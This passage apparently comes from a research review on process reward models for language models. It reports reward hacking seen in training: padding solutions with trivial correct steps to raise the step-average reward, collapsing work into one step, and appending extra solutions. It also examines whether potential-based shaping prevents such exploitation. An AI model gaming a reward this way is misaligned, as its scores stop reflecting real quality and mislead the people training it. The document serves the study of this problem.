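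*ScalePRM* (2025) reports similar behaviour. When the reward combined a verdict on the whole solution with the average score of its steps, the model wrote more and more steps. For example, if three of four steps are correct, adding six trivial correct ones raises the average from 75% to 90%. The average had a 40% weight, so the reward rises by 0.06 even though the solution is no better. With another reward, the model put everything into a single step. Without strict rules on the format of the final answer, it appended extra solutions.

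Potential-based shaping could in principle prevent padding, because the total shaping reward wouldn't depend on the number of steps. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a score for the quality of the reasoning so far as the potential, and includes a proof that the best policy doesn't change. But the score isn't reset to zero at the end, so the shaping rewards add up to the score of the finished response. Two correct responses with different scores then earn different rewards, which changes the set of best policies.

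Nobody seems to have published an experiment that converts step rewards a language model has learned to exploit into the exact potential-based form and checks whether the exploitation stops. The nearest evidence is from the robots that Müller and Kudenko trained with image comparisons. Even if the conversion stopped the exploitation, it would remove much of the feedback in some training methods. If a method gives every word in a response the same credit, based only on the response's total reward, exact potential-based shaping adds the same constant to that total for every response to a given problem, so the model learns nothing from the shaping.
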